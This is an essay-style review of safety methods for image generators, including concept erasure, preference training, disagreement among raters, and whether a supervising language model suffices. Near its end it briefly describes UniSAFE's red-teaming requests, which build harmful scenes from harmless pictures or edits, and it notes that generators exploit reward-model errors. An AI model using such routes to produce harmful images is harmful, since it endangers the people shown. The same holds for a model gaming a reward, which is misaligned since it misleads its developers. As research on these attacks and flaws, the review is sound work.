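Here s is the encoded list, and the bracket in the second line is the change the list makes to the noise prediction. The factor m sets the strength of the steering and is zero wherever the prompt isn't moving the picture towards the unwanted content, so an ordinary landscape should hardly change. In most settings the steering starts only after several steps, when the picture's overall composition is already set.

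Schramowski and colleagues tested this on the same 4,703 prompts, collected from real users. Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures 39% of the time, and the strongest steering reduced this to 9%. The true rate after steering may be lower, because their classifiers also wrongly flagged roughly 9% of harmless pictures. In a separate study with general prompts, about 64% of users judged the steered pictures at least as good as the originals.

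The strength can be adjusted after training, unlike the training data. The weakest setting could leave nudity in an oil painting, while a medium setting tended to add a bikini and stronger settings tended to add a dress. An artist and a company that makes an app for four-year-olds can therefore use the same generator with different settings.

Steering depends on the knowledge that a data filter tries to remove. A generator can't steer away from nudity unless it can predict what nudity would look like, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against deleting all such material from the training data. But when the team added steering to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, the combination worked better than either method alone, presumably because the filter was imperfect and left the model enough knowledge to steer with.

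Safe Latent Diffusion is closer to restraint than to inability, because the generator can still produce the content but a rule suppresses it. However, the rule applies the same list to every request, whatever the user's purpose. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove the rule.

### Editing a trained generator

Gandikota and colleagues trained the effect of steering into the generator's parameters so that there would be no separate step for users to skip. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the unwanted concept and no pictures.

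It starts with two copies of the generator. One stays frozen and acts as a teacher, and the other is the copy to edit. The edited copy begins a picture from the concept's name, for example "nudity", and stops partway through removing the noise. The frozen copy then makes two noise predictions for this half-finished picture, one with the name and one without it. The program combines them into a target:

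target = e(x) − n[e(x,c) − e(x)]

The term in brackets is how much the prediction changes when the name "nudity" is included. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this difference to make the concept more visible, whereas the target subtracts n times the difference. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it, then at n = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Over 1,000 cycles, using new half-finished pictures each time, the program adjusts the edited copy to bring its prediction for "nudity" close to the target. Afterwards, a request for nudity steers the generator away from it.

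The result depends on which parameters the developer edits. Changing only the parameters that connect the prompt's words to the picture works well for removing an artist's style, because the effect is largely limited to prompts that name the artist. To remove nudity, Gandikota and colleagues changed the other parameters instead, so that the edit would work even when the prompt didn't mention it.

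On the 4,703 prompts, the edited version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 134 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 before the edit and 417 for the retrained version 2.0. The short edit therefore removed more nudity than expensive retraining on filtered data. The edit also worked well on artistic styles. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture came from a particular artist. The generator's imitations scored 3.21 before the edit, slightly more than genuine works by similar artists, and 1.12 after it.

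Removing whole objects was harder. When ten kinds of object were erased one at a time, an image classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. For "church", the edit mainly removed the crosses and left the buildings. The edit for "French horn" removed the instrument almost entirely but distorted many of the other objects.

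A larger n removes more of the concept but does more damage. At n = 1, the edit removed 83% of the nudity and lowered recognition of ordinary objects by 7%. At n = 10, the figures were 92% and 34%. Beyond diffusion models, *Obliviate* (2026) applies a similar target to autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece, and describes the same tradeoff between erasure and quality.

Other methods need no gradual training. A closed-form edit calculates new values for the parameters that connect words to pictures, so that the generator treats an unwanted word like a harmless one and treats other words much as before. The method in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) changes a generator in about three seconds. A developer could use such an edit to respond to a problem that appears after release, when retraining would take months.

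### How much damage erasure does

Researchers also have to test what an edited generator can still draw, because one that returned only black squares would never draw nudity. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used harmless prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog", that require the generator to get the colours, numbers and positions of objects right. They also rewrote 200 nudity prompts to remove only the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man".

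| Method | Success at removing nudity | Change in score on colours, numbers and positions | Change in score on rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% |
| UCE, a closed-form edit | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that removing nudity consistently weakens these skills. Their figures support a weaker claim. EraseDiff ruined the generator, but ResAlign-u and ACE removed nearly all the nudity with little or no average loss on general prompts. ACE's score for placing objects correctly fell by 31%, though better scores for texture and shape offset this in the average. Both methods also lost more on the rewritten prompts, which are closest to what they erased.

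Erasing a concept can damage a model's pictures of related subjects, and this damage is easy to miss. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticises the usual tests because most of their prompts have little to do with the erased concept. A developer who removes cats and then checks pictures of buses could miss damage to pictures of tigers.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *Erasing More Than Intended?* and applied it to five erasure methods, using more than 100 concepts. After they erased "koala", the generator also had trouble with tree kangaroos. When they erased the painter Hieronymus Bosch, it could no longer imitate Albrecht Altdorfer properly. When the original generator was asked for subjects that look similar to the erased ones, an automatic check recognised the right subject in 85.0% of its pictures. Four of the five methods reduced this to between 64% and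 67%. The fifth, UCE, kept it at 82.7%, but the erased subject was still recognisable in 41.8% of the pictures meant to lack it.

The losses were larger for artists. A method called Receler reduced recognition of similar artists from 69.0% to 22.8%. Amara and colleagues, most of them at Google, concluded that generators edited in these ways were not ready for deployment.

Newer methods seem to do better. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that one existing method, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, removed the target every time but lowered the average score for how well pictures match their prompts from 25.75 to 14.07. The paper's new method removed the target 96.83% of the time and lowered the score only to 24.57. Developers often test their own methods under favourable conditions, so these gains may be smaller elsewhere.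 Still, they make it hard to argue that removal inevitably does serious damage.

*OPSD-Erase* (2026) describes removing ten everyday subjects at once from Z-Image, a more recent generator, with little loss on harmless prompts. Each subject has a replacement, so a request for a cat produces a dog and a request for wine produces milk. The replacements make the edit tidy, but the user isn't told when the generator substitutes one subject for another.

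### Avoiding a concept or losing it

An edited generator that never draws a dog may only have stopped connecting the word "dog" with pictures of dogs, or it may have lost the ability to draw one. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes these two mechanisms. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the generator when the prompt names the concept, and much of the underlying knowledge may survive. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still leads towards the concept, but the edit has made pictures of it so unlikely that the generator produces something similar instead.

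The difference hardly shows with ordinary prompts. After Lu and colleagues used UCE, which they class as avoidance, a classifier found the erased concept in only 4.4% of pictures, compared with 0.6% after a method that directly trains the generator to make the concept unlikely. The side effects differed much more, with the classifier recognising unrelated concepts in 75.0% of pictures after UCE and 52.2% after the more destructive method. Erased content has often proved recoverable, a problem that both Lu and colleagues and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) examine.

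A developer who wants to avoid side effects may therefore end up with a generator that can still produce the content they tried to remove, but doesn't for ordinary requests. This isn't useful restraint, because the generator doesn't distinguish good requests from bad ones. It may be enough to protect a family from unexpected nudity, but it is a poor basis for promising that a model can't produce certain content.

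### Erasing a combination and keeping its parts

Harmless subjects can combine into a harmful picture, so developers would like to erase a combination such as "kids drink wine" from a model while keeping its ability to depict kids and wine separately. Nie and colleagues built a method called COGFD to do this. A language model first lists other combinations with the same theme, such as "boys drink beer", and breaks each one into its parts. A second copy of the language model checks the list.

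The program then trains the generator so that its noise predictions move away from the original generator's for each combination but stay close to them for each separate part. It applies this training only to the early steps of generation, which determine the main shapes. Restricting the edit to the final steps, which add detail, did little to remove the combination.

In one test, Nie and colleagues erased combinations of an object and a style, such as a cat in a sketch style, and then asked for the same object in other styles. The original generator drew a recognisable object in 98.8% of pictures, compared with 93.7% after erasure with COGFD and 47.5% after erasure with ESD. When they kept the style and changed the object, a classifier recognised the style in 92.2% of pictures after COGFD and 41.1% after ESD. This is good evidence that erasing a combination need not destroy its parts, at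 least in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The choice of which combinations to erase is more troubling than the technique. The ten themes that Nie and colleagues treat as inappropriate include underage labour, pregnant women smoking, and Muslims with pork or alcohol. A history teacher might want a picture of children in a Victorian factory, and a health service might want a pregnant smoker on a warning poster. Some Muslims drink alcohol, and a generator that could never show this would impose a religious norm on people who may not share it. More precise erasure lets a developer remove exactly the intended scene, but it doesn't show that every use of the scene is wrong.

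### Why a subject is a poor stand-in for harm

Harm often depends on how someone uses a picture, whether the person shown agreed to it, or what it encourages viewers to admire. A list of subjects to remove doesn't account for any of this. If a developer removes nudity, an anatomy teacher loses a diagram, a painter loses a reclining figure in the style of Titian, and a historian may lose a picture illustrating the treatment of concentration camp prisoners. Removing the swastika would remove museum scenes as well as posters that glorify it.

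Removal can also be too narrow. Wang and colleagues criticise Safe Latent Diffusion for covering only concepts defined in advance. Removing nudity and blood does not stop a model from generating a humiliating picture of a clothed person.

Defenders of removal can reply that a developer doesn't have to remove every subject that someone could misuse. Some subjects have few legitimate uses, or users can easily get what they need another way. A medical publisher, for example, can hire an illustrator or use a specialised generator, and may prefer to because general-purpose generators make anatomical mistakes. This reply is somewhat persuasive when the potential harm is severe, as with the combination that worried Mostaque. It is much less persuasive for violence or political symbols, which appear throughout history and news and which many people have good reasons to depict.

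### The same question in language models

Developers of language models also filter training data and try to remove knowledge from trained models, which is usually called unlearning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) evaluates erasure in two small language models by checking whether knowledge of neighbouring topics survives, whether general knowledge does, and whether the erasure lasts. Researchers ask similar questions about image generators, using related concepts such as cats and tigers.

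The techniques transfer less easily from language models to diffusion models. Nie and colleagues note that researchers have identified parts of language models that store much of their factual knowledge, but that it is unclear where diffusion models store theirs.

Developers also want to remove different things from language models and image generators. With language models they often want to remove facts, such as the steps for making a weapon, and a model that has lost those facts probably can't rebuild them just by combining ordinary words. An image generator, however, can often assemble a forbidden scene from ordinary parts. This difference depends more on whether the content is factual or a scene than on whether the model produces text or pictures. A language model can also write a cruel or sexual story with everyday vocabulary, and an image generator that draws accurate laboratory diagrams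 is reproducing facts.

A chatbot needs some knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise requests it should refuse, so removing that knowledge can make it worse at refusing. A company with a separate image generator can avoid this problem by keeping the knowledge in the model that checks requests and removing only the generator's ability to depict the subject. This is probably harder in native image generation, where one model does both jobs.

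### The case for removal in open-weight models

A company that runs its own generator can leave the model able to draw nudity and rely on checks outside the model, so that it can give an anatomy teacher images it would refuse a harasser. The developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone use such checks. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion with a filter for explicit images, but Gandikota and colleagues point out that users could easily disable it because the code was public.

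For such a developer, removal has an advantage even if a determined person can undo it. An automatic detector found only 1.5% of the prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected to be toxic as text, so harmful pictures can easily reach people who never asked for them. Someone who downloads a generator to illustrate a children's story has no reason to undo an edit, so it keeps protecting them. People who want the removed content have to do extra work, which will deter some of them.

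Removing content from a new model can burden honest users, and its effect on misuse is limited because older open-weight models can already draw what the new one can't. But newer generators are more realistic and follow instructions better, so what they leave out still matters. Removal also helps people who would otherwise receive explicit pictures by accident.

The case for removal is strongest when the list is short and limited to content that can cause severe harm and has few legitimate uses. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses their steering method to disclose what it suppresses, and the same advice suits permanent edits. A developer can publish the list of removals with the model, so that a medical illustrator who needs the removed content knows to choose a different model.

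## Training generators on human judgments

Preference training changes what a generator tends to draw by adjusting it towards pictures that people have chosen over others, whereas removing content limits what it can draw. Many developers already use preference training to make pictures more attractive. Whether it can also teach a generator fairness or respect depends on what people were judging when they chose, and on which people the developers asked.

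### How people's choices reach the generator

The method of training image generators on human judgments came from language models. People compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and developers trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, this procedure led to ChatGPT. For an image generator, people instead compare two pictures made from the same prompt.

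The reward model gives each picture a score, r, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the choices:

P(people choose A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If picture A scores 2 and picture B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

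ImageReward and the Human Preference Score, both from 2023, were early reward models for pictures. Each started as a model that matches pictures with text and was trained further on people's choices. The datasets have since grown. Pick-a-Pic v2 holds about 900,000 pairs of pictures, and the newer HPDv3 holds 1.17 million.

Developers then have to adjust the generator. ImageReward describes one way to do this. Because a reward model is itself a neural network, a program can calculate how a small change in a picture would change its score, and trace that back to the generator's parameters. Other researchers treated each denoising step as a decision and used reinforcement learning. GRPO, which the Qwen Team used for its 2026 generator, is a reinforcement learning method of this kind. The generator makes a batch of pictures from one prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the batch's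 average more likely.

Reward models make mistakes, and a generator trained hard enough will find them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists this among the method's main drawbacks. Developers therefore often add a penalty for drifting away from the original generator:

goal = average score − β × drift

A large β keeps the generator close to where it started, and a small β lets it pursue the score.

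#### Replacing probability with denoising error

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. For language models, it raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. These probabilities are easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to each word and the probability of a whole answer is their product.

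Diffusion models provide no such number. Countless sequences of noisy pictures could lead to the same finished picture, and its probability would depend on all of them. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues developed, uses denoising error instead, the same squared error in predicting noise that developers reduce in ordinary training. A network tends to predict noise more accurately for the kinds of pictures it is likely to make, so a low error can stand in for a high probability. If E is the error of the generator in training and F is the error of the frozen copy, the loss for one pair is

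loss = −log σ(−k{[E(chosen) − F(chosen)] − [E(rejected) − F(rejected)]})

Here k is a positive constant that sets how strongly a difference in error affects the loss. Suppose k is 100 and the frozen copy has an error of 0.10 on both pictures. The generator starts with the same errors, so the loss starts at 0.69. If training lowers the generator's error on the chosen picture to 0.08 and raises its error on the rejected one to 0.11, the expression in braces is −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03, and the loss falls to about 0.05.

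The formula can give a low loss even when the generator gets worse at both pictures, including the one people liked. If the generator's errors rise to 0.12 on the chosen picture and 0.15 on the rejected one, the braces again contain 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, so the loss is just as low as before. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) points out that widening the margin between the two pictures does not guarantee that the generator preserves the preferred one.

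Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, show another problem with a toy example. They trained a small diffusion model on points in eight clusters, labelled half of the clusters as good, and applied Diffusion-DPO. The results strayed from the intended distribution, and after long training the model lost much of its variety. Their remedy is to keep the original generator and treat the tuned one as a source of guidance:

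guided prediction = original + w[tuned − original]

The method uses the formula that makes pictures follow a prompt, but replaces the prompt with people's preferences. In tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion, it achieved higher reward scores than ordinary Diffusion-DPO and kept more variety. Users can also adjust w, which controls how strongly the preferences apply, so someone who dislikes the average person's taste could reduce its influence.

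The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied Diffusion-DPO to their large models, but generators have received much less alignment research than language models. Only 6.5% of the alignment studies in the survey's January 2026 count concerned diffusion models.

### What people are judging

The generator learns whatever guided people's choices, because these formulas have no term for beauty or morality. The evidence suggests that people chose mostly by taste and by how well the output matched the prompt.

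In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of pictures from 14 open models. The raters judged each pair on six qualities, including beauty, anatomy and the presence of the requested objects, and then overall. Overall ratings closely followed beauty. They also followed the other qualities, except the presence of the requested objects, which mattered surprisingly little. AI researchers are an unusual group, but a check with college students gave similar ratings.

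The order was different for video. *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the video people considered more helpful was usually the one that followed the instructions better, with a correlation of 0.85. The raters had first answered a question about instructions, which may have made them think about instructions when judging helpfulness, and the video generators of the time often failed to follow a prompt at all.

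#### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

When a user asks for an unattractive picture, a generator cannot both follow the request and make the picture attractive. Guo and colleagues built a test from such requests. They took 300 ordinary captions and 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, colour and detail, from an existing rating guide. A language model then rewrote each caption as a request for features listed as bad in the guide, for example a motorcycle race in which the riders are tiny, blurred and obscured by visual noise. Ten generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten version.

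The researchers then had reward models score both pictures against the rewritten prompt. A large multimodal model, whose judgments agreed well with people's, determined which picture was the better match. HPSv3, a 2025 successor to the Human Preference Score, scored that picture higher only 38.1% of the time, which is below chance. The figure was 56.5% for HPSv2.1, 76.2% for ImageReward and 85.1% for PickScore. It was 96.5% for BLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and was not trained on preferences.

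BLIP's score is less impressive than it looks, because the published figures imply that the ugly picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten. A checker that simply favored ugly pictures would also have done well. The same imbalance makes HPSv3's result hard to defend, because it kept choosing the pretty picture when the prompt plainly described the ugly one.

Generators trained on such scores partly share the fault. The researchers scored both pictures with HPSv3 against the original caption, so a generator that obeyed the request for ugliness should show a large fall:

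| Generator | Further training | Change in score when the prompt asks for ugliness |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None by others | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux | On HPSv2.1 and prompt fidelity | −1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None by others | −5.2 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | On general taste | −2.8 |
| SDXL | None by others | −4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | On general taste | −4.2 |
| Nano Banana, from Google | Not public | −9.4 |

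DanceFlux is the clearest case. About 64% of the time, the picture it made when asked for ugliness was no closer to what the user wanted than the one it made from the ordinary caption. The pattern isn't universal, since Playground's score fell as far as SDXL's, though from a higher starting point. Nano Banana makes conventionally attractive pictures and can still produce ugly ones on request.

Guo and colleagues also used reward models to score real art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive AI pictures typically get between 10 and 15. About 10,000 artworks from a research collection scored well below AI pictures, and some reward models scored them below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini. Some of this gap may arise because reward models learn mainly from photographs and AI pictures rather than paintings. The researchers reply that, whatever the cause,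 training on these scores steers generators away from such styles.

### When a taste becomes a value judgment

Some tastes, such as a liking for sharp focus, have no bearing on how anyone should live, and training a generator on them wrongs nobody. Other tastes concern the people in the picture. Suppose raters compare two pictures of "a nurse after a night shift". One nurse smiles in soft light, and the other slumps on a bench under a fluorescent tube. If most raters choose the smiling nurse because that picture is nicer to look at, the reward model learns to score pictures of cheerful nurses higher. A generator trained on it will then show nursing as cheerful work by default, which is a claim about nursing that no rater meant to make.

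Guo and colleagues found that reward models and generators tended to disfavour negative emotions, with HPSv3 and DanceFlux showing the largest effect. They call this bias "toxic positivity" and argue that fear, sadness and anger help people recognise danger and sympathise with others. Reward models are also known to favour attractive faces, which raises the same concern, because raters may let a person's looks influence their judgment of the picture without realising it.

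Researchers could test whether a reward model is rating the people in pictures as well as the pictures themselves. They could give it pairs of pictures that differ only in a person's expression, age or weight, with a prompt that mentions none of these, and see whether the score changes.

A generator's trained taste also raises a moral question when it overrides the user's request, even if the picture contains no people. Defenders of aesthetic training can argue that a default that pleases most users is ordinary product design, and that blur and bad lighting are defects. Guo and colleagues accept defaults that users can override. They answer that clarity is the only one of their 12 qualities whose absence could count as a technical defect, and that photographers use even blur on purpose. Their complaint about ignored requests is convincing, but their description of the result as "aesthetic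 authoritarianism" is less so, because someone who wants ugly pictures can use a different generator, and some of these failures may reflect weak prompt-following more than an imposed ideal.

### Training on values directly

To teach a generator about harm or fairness, developers have to collect examples that differ in those respects. Wang and colleagues did this in 2024 for LiVO, the system whose second encoder adds a written principle to the prompt. A separate component first chooses the principle from a fixed list, or chooses none if the prompt doesn't need one.

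They trained the encoder on 86,030 pairs of pictures. Although the method was originally based on human preferences, no person chose between the pictures in each pair. For a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", software generated doctors of each sex and race. It labelled a picture "preferred" if Stable Diffusion by default showed that group in less than an equal share of its pictures, and "dispreferred" otherwise. This rule assumes that fair portrayal means equal shares, which is disputed. It also counts a single picture of a male doctor as a violation of equality, although bias is a property of many pictures together. For nudity, blood and horror, the preferred picture was an edited version of the offending one.

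The loss compares denoising errors with and without the principle. Let V be the error with it and U the error without it:

loss = max(0, γ₁ + β[V(preferred) − U(preferred)]) + max(0, γ₂ + α[U(dispreferred) − V(dispreferred)])

Each half falls to zero once the error has moved far enough. With the settings Wang and colleagues used, this happens when the principle has lowered the error on the preferred picture by 0.001 and raised it on the other by the same amount. After that, training no longer rewards making the generator even worse at the dispreferred picture. This limit protects against the kind of damage ordinary DPO permits. Without it, the generator lost most of its ability to follow prompts in the tests on toxic content.

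The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were substantial but incomplete:

| Measure | Before | With LiVO |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the shares of men and women, in percentage points | 56.3 | 33.7 |
| Gap between the most and least common race | 56.9 | 33.4 |
| Toxic pictures from prompts about nudity | 91.4% | 12.3% |
| Toxic pictures from bloody prompts | 64.3% | 1.5% |
| Match with prompts about nudity, blood and horror | 29.8 | 24.1 |

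The poorer match in the last row is partly intended, since a picture that leaves out the blood can't fully match a bloody prompt. Specialised methods did better on single problems. One designed only to reduce bias cut the gap between men and women to 2.9 points, but it damaged the pictures more. LiVO's advantage was that one encoder could handle several principles.

Wang and colleagues concluded that DPO, as developed for language models, does not suit image generators. Their evidence is limited because they used DPO only to train the small second encoder and left the generator unchanged. Later work suggests otherwise. In *DETONATE*, presented in 2026, Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues took about 25,000 prompts from collections of hate speech about race, gender and disability. They generated ten pictures for each prompt and assembled about 100,000 pairs of one hateful and one harmless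 picture. SDXL's toxicity score fell from 0.31 to 0.19 after training with Diffusion-DPO, and to 0.12 with the paper's own extension of the method.

The technique used to teach generators taste can therefore also teach them to avoid some harmful content, if the training pairs differ in harm. But *DETONATE* covers only hatred visible without reading the prompt. A multimodal model did much of the labelling and people checked its work. Such a model will be better at spotting a slur on a sign than a condescending portrait.

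#### Helpful videos and harmless ones

A rater choosing the better of two videos may find that one follows the prompt and the other is safe. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their dataset contains 51,691 comparisons and 57,333 videos generated from 14,711 prompts. Before comparing two videos for safety, raters checked each for 12 kinds of harm, including child abuse, racial discrimination and gore. They judged each video together with its prompt because a video that is harmless alone can be harmful as a response to a particular request.

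For prompts that might lead to harm, the video judged more helpful was also judged more harmful 53.4% of the time. Training on helpfulness alone would therefore push the generator towards the more harmful video for about half of these prompts. Scoring helpfulness and safety separately shows where they conflict, but someone still has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

Dai and colleagues tried to improve both helpfulness and harmlessness. They ran one experiment on the model that rewrites prompts and another on the video generator. In each, they generated several candidates, kept the one with the best weighted score, and trained on it. Helpfulness clearly rose in both experiments, but harmlessness hardly changed. They add that a refusal is hard to define for a video generator, so training has no target equivalent to a language model's helpful refusal.

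### Whose judgment of harm

Separate scores don't help when people disagree about the harm itself. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement with a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 637 raters from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Raters from 20 to 30 of the groups judged each of 1,000 pictures together with its prompt. They rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found the picture and how harmful they thought others would find it.

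Overall agreement was only 0.24, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. This figure exaggerates how much people disagree about generated pictures in general, because the researchers deliberately chose pictures that earlier raters had disagreed about. One prompt was "muslim drinking", a subject close to one that Nie and colleagues treated as inappropriate and erased.

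Differences between large groups were real but small. The chance that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 55%, where 50% would mean no difference. The corresponding figure was 57% for Black and White raters and 50.3% for the youngest and oldest raters. All these gaps narrowed when raters judged how others would feel, which suggests that they knew something about views they didn't share.

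Combining characteristics such as age and ethnicity revealed stronger agreement within some groups. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Young raters as a whole scored 1.04, but young Black raters scored about 1.4, and Black raters in the middle age range about 1.3. Most other groups scored close to 1. For most people in the study, then, a developer could learn little from their age, gender and ethnicity about which pictures they would object to.

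The type of harm mattered too. The researchers simulated ordinary safety reviews, in which five people rate a picture and their average rating determines whether it passes. Among the 450 pictures chosen for possible bias, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that panels of everyone else passed. White panels passed 17 that panels of everyone else flagged. In each comparison, the panels disagreed in this way on only about 4% to 6% of the pictures.

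Existing safety checks did worst on bias. Two automatic classifiers and professional raters following a written policy all passed 307 of the 450 pictures, and the larger panel considered many of those 307 harmful. These disagreements aren't necessarily mistakes by the professionals, who may have correctly applied a narrower definition of harm. The study didn't record the professionals' backgrounds, so it can't separate the effect of training from that of experience.

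### One score for people who disagree

A reward model gives each picture one score, so developers have to combine these conflicting ratings. Suppose 80 raters from one group give a picture a harm score of 1 and 20 raters from another give it a 5. The average is 1.8, and the picture passes. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, the average is 3, and it may not pass. No choice of weights is neutral, and a developer who averages the ratings without considering the question still weights each group by how many of its members were recruited.

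Training can then turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Suppose 60% of people prefer picture A to picture B. The reward model represents this faithfully, with a difference in score that makes the odds 1.5 to 1. But if the original generator was equally likely to make either picture, the best solution to the training goal described earlier makes the odds

1.5 to the power of 1/β

At β = 1, the generator makes picture A 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds of A over B are about 58 to 1, so A appears 98% of the time and the 40% who preferred B hardly ever see it. The form of the penalty also matters. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares several measures of drift and finds that the choice strongly affects how much variety a developer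 gives up for better agreement with human preferences.

Rastogi and colleagues favour pluralistic alignment, in which a developer can steer a system towards different people's values instead of training it on an average of them. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a version for individuals that extends Diffusion-DPO to take account of the user. This would suit disagreements about what people want to see. Someone who finds blood upsetting and someone who illustrates crime novels could use the same generator with different limits.

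Steering by group is less attractive. A system that infers a user's ethnicity and adjusts its pictures accordingly would treat that person as a typical member of the group, which is close to stereotyping. DIVE also gives little reason to think such steering would be accurate, because members of most groups agreed only weakly with each other. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small language model to rate pictures as a member of a particular group, the correlation between its ratings and that group's rose from 0.02 to about 0.23, which is still low. The rise was similar for every group, so the instruction may simply have made the model rate more carefully, whichever group it was given. A good test would be to give the model one group and compare its ratings with another's. A stronger model would probably do better.

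Letting users choose does nothing to protect other people from harm. A man who wants a picture of his colleague undressed would choose the most permissive setting, and his tolerance for the picture is irrelevant to her complaint. The same is true of a picture that degrades an ethnic group the user doesn't belong to. DIVE's separate questions about harm to oneself and harm to others come closer to capturing this distinction than a single score does, but "others" means other viewers and not necessarily the people shown.

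A developer could therefore let viewers choose what they are comfortable seeing and set common limits for harm to other people. It would still have to decide whose objections count when setting those limits. Averaging ratings can hide a small group's serious complaint, but letting any group block a picture would stop a great deal of satire and religious art. By keeping each group's ratings separate, the developer could at least identify pictures that a small group seriously objects to and have people review them.

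Language models face the same difficulty, since developers also train them on pooled judgments, and earlier research on chatbots found that raters' backgrounds affected what they considered unsafe. But a language model has more ways to deal with a disagreement once someone raises it. If asked about a cartoon of a Muslim man drinking wine, it can explain why some people would find it insulting, why others would see an ordinary evening, and how the caption might matter. A generator asked to draw the cartoon must either include the wine or leave it out, and any explanation has to go in accompanying text.

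## Whether an aligned language model in control is enough

In many products, a chat model now stands between the user and the generator, and can supply the questions, explanations and refusals that a generator can't. That suggests a simple case against training generators on values:

1. Deciding whether and how to depict something is mostly a matter of understanding language and people's intentions.
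2. Aligned language models understand both well.
3. A language model can write the prompt, plan the picture and check the result.

So developers only need to align the language model.

The argument has force because many of the hard cases depend on facts that no picture contains, such as whether a user is preparing a history lesson or whether a colleague agreed to appear. Similarly, a newspaper editor who commissions every drawing and inspects it before printing can keep bad ones out, even if the illustrator has terrible judgment. But this arrangement fails if the editor can't recognise a bad drawing or if the illustrator also sells drawings directly to the public.

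### From a separate tool to one system

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o's native image generation, so the same model both conversed with users and generated images. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that users could now refine images through ordinary conversation. In one demonstration, it started with a picture of a cat, added a detective hat and a monocle, and then turned the result into a video game scene.

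ChatGPT Images 2.0 added a thinking mode in April 2026. According to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, this mode structures the visual task and looks up current information before generating anything. It can also produce up to eight linked pictures with the same characters.

These designs support two versions of the argument, and evidence against one doesn't refute the other. If one model both converses and draws, the alignment it learned for text might carry over to its pictures. If a reasoning model supervises the drawing, that alignment doesn't need to carry over, as long as the supervision works.

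### Does alignment in text carry over to pictures?

Unified multimodal models can both interpret and produce text and pictures. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested such models and a few related systems on 6,802 requests designed to lead to harmful output. They described a realistic scene around a forbidden element, then wrote several kinds of request that could lead to that scene. One request might describe the scene in words, while another might supply two harmless pictures and ask the system to combine them. Three AI judges decided whether each result was harmful, and their scores closely matched those of human raters.

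| What the system had to do | Harmful results, GPT-5 | Harmful results, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Write text from a written request | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Draw a picture from a written request | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit a picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combine pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Edit a picture over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |

Of the 12 systems that could generate both text and images from a written request, 11 produced harmful images more often than harmful text. Most of GPT-5's refusals of text requests came from the model itself, in words, but every refusal of an image request by GPT-5 or Gemini came from a filter that blocked the request.

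The gap for GPT-5 is large, but comparing text with picture requests gives weaker evidence than comparing different kinds of picture request. Lee and colleagues built the picture requests from 781 harmful scenes and the text requests from 1,226 other descriptions, which were sorted into different categories of harm. The scenes may have been harder to recognise as harmful. The Gemini scores also come from two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text, so we can learn little from them about transfer within one model. If a filter stops the obvious requests first, the model also has fewer left to refuse.

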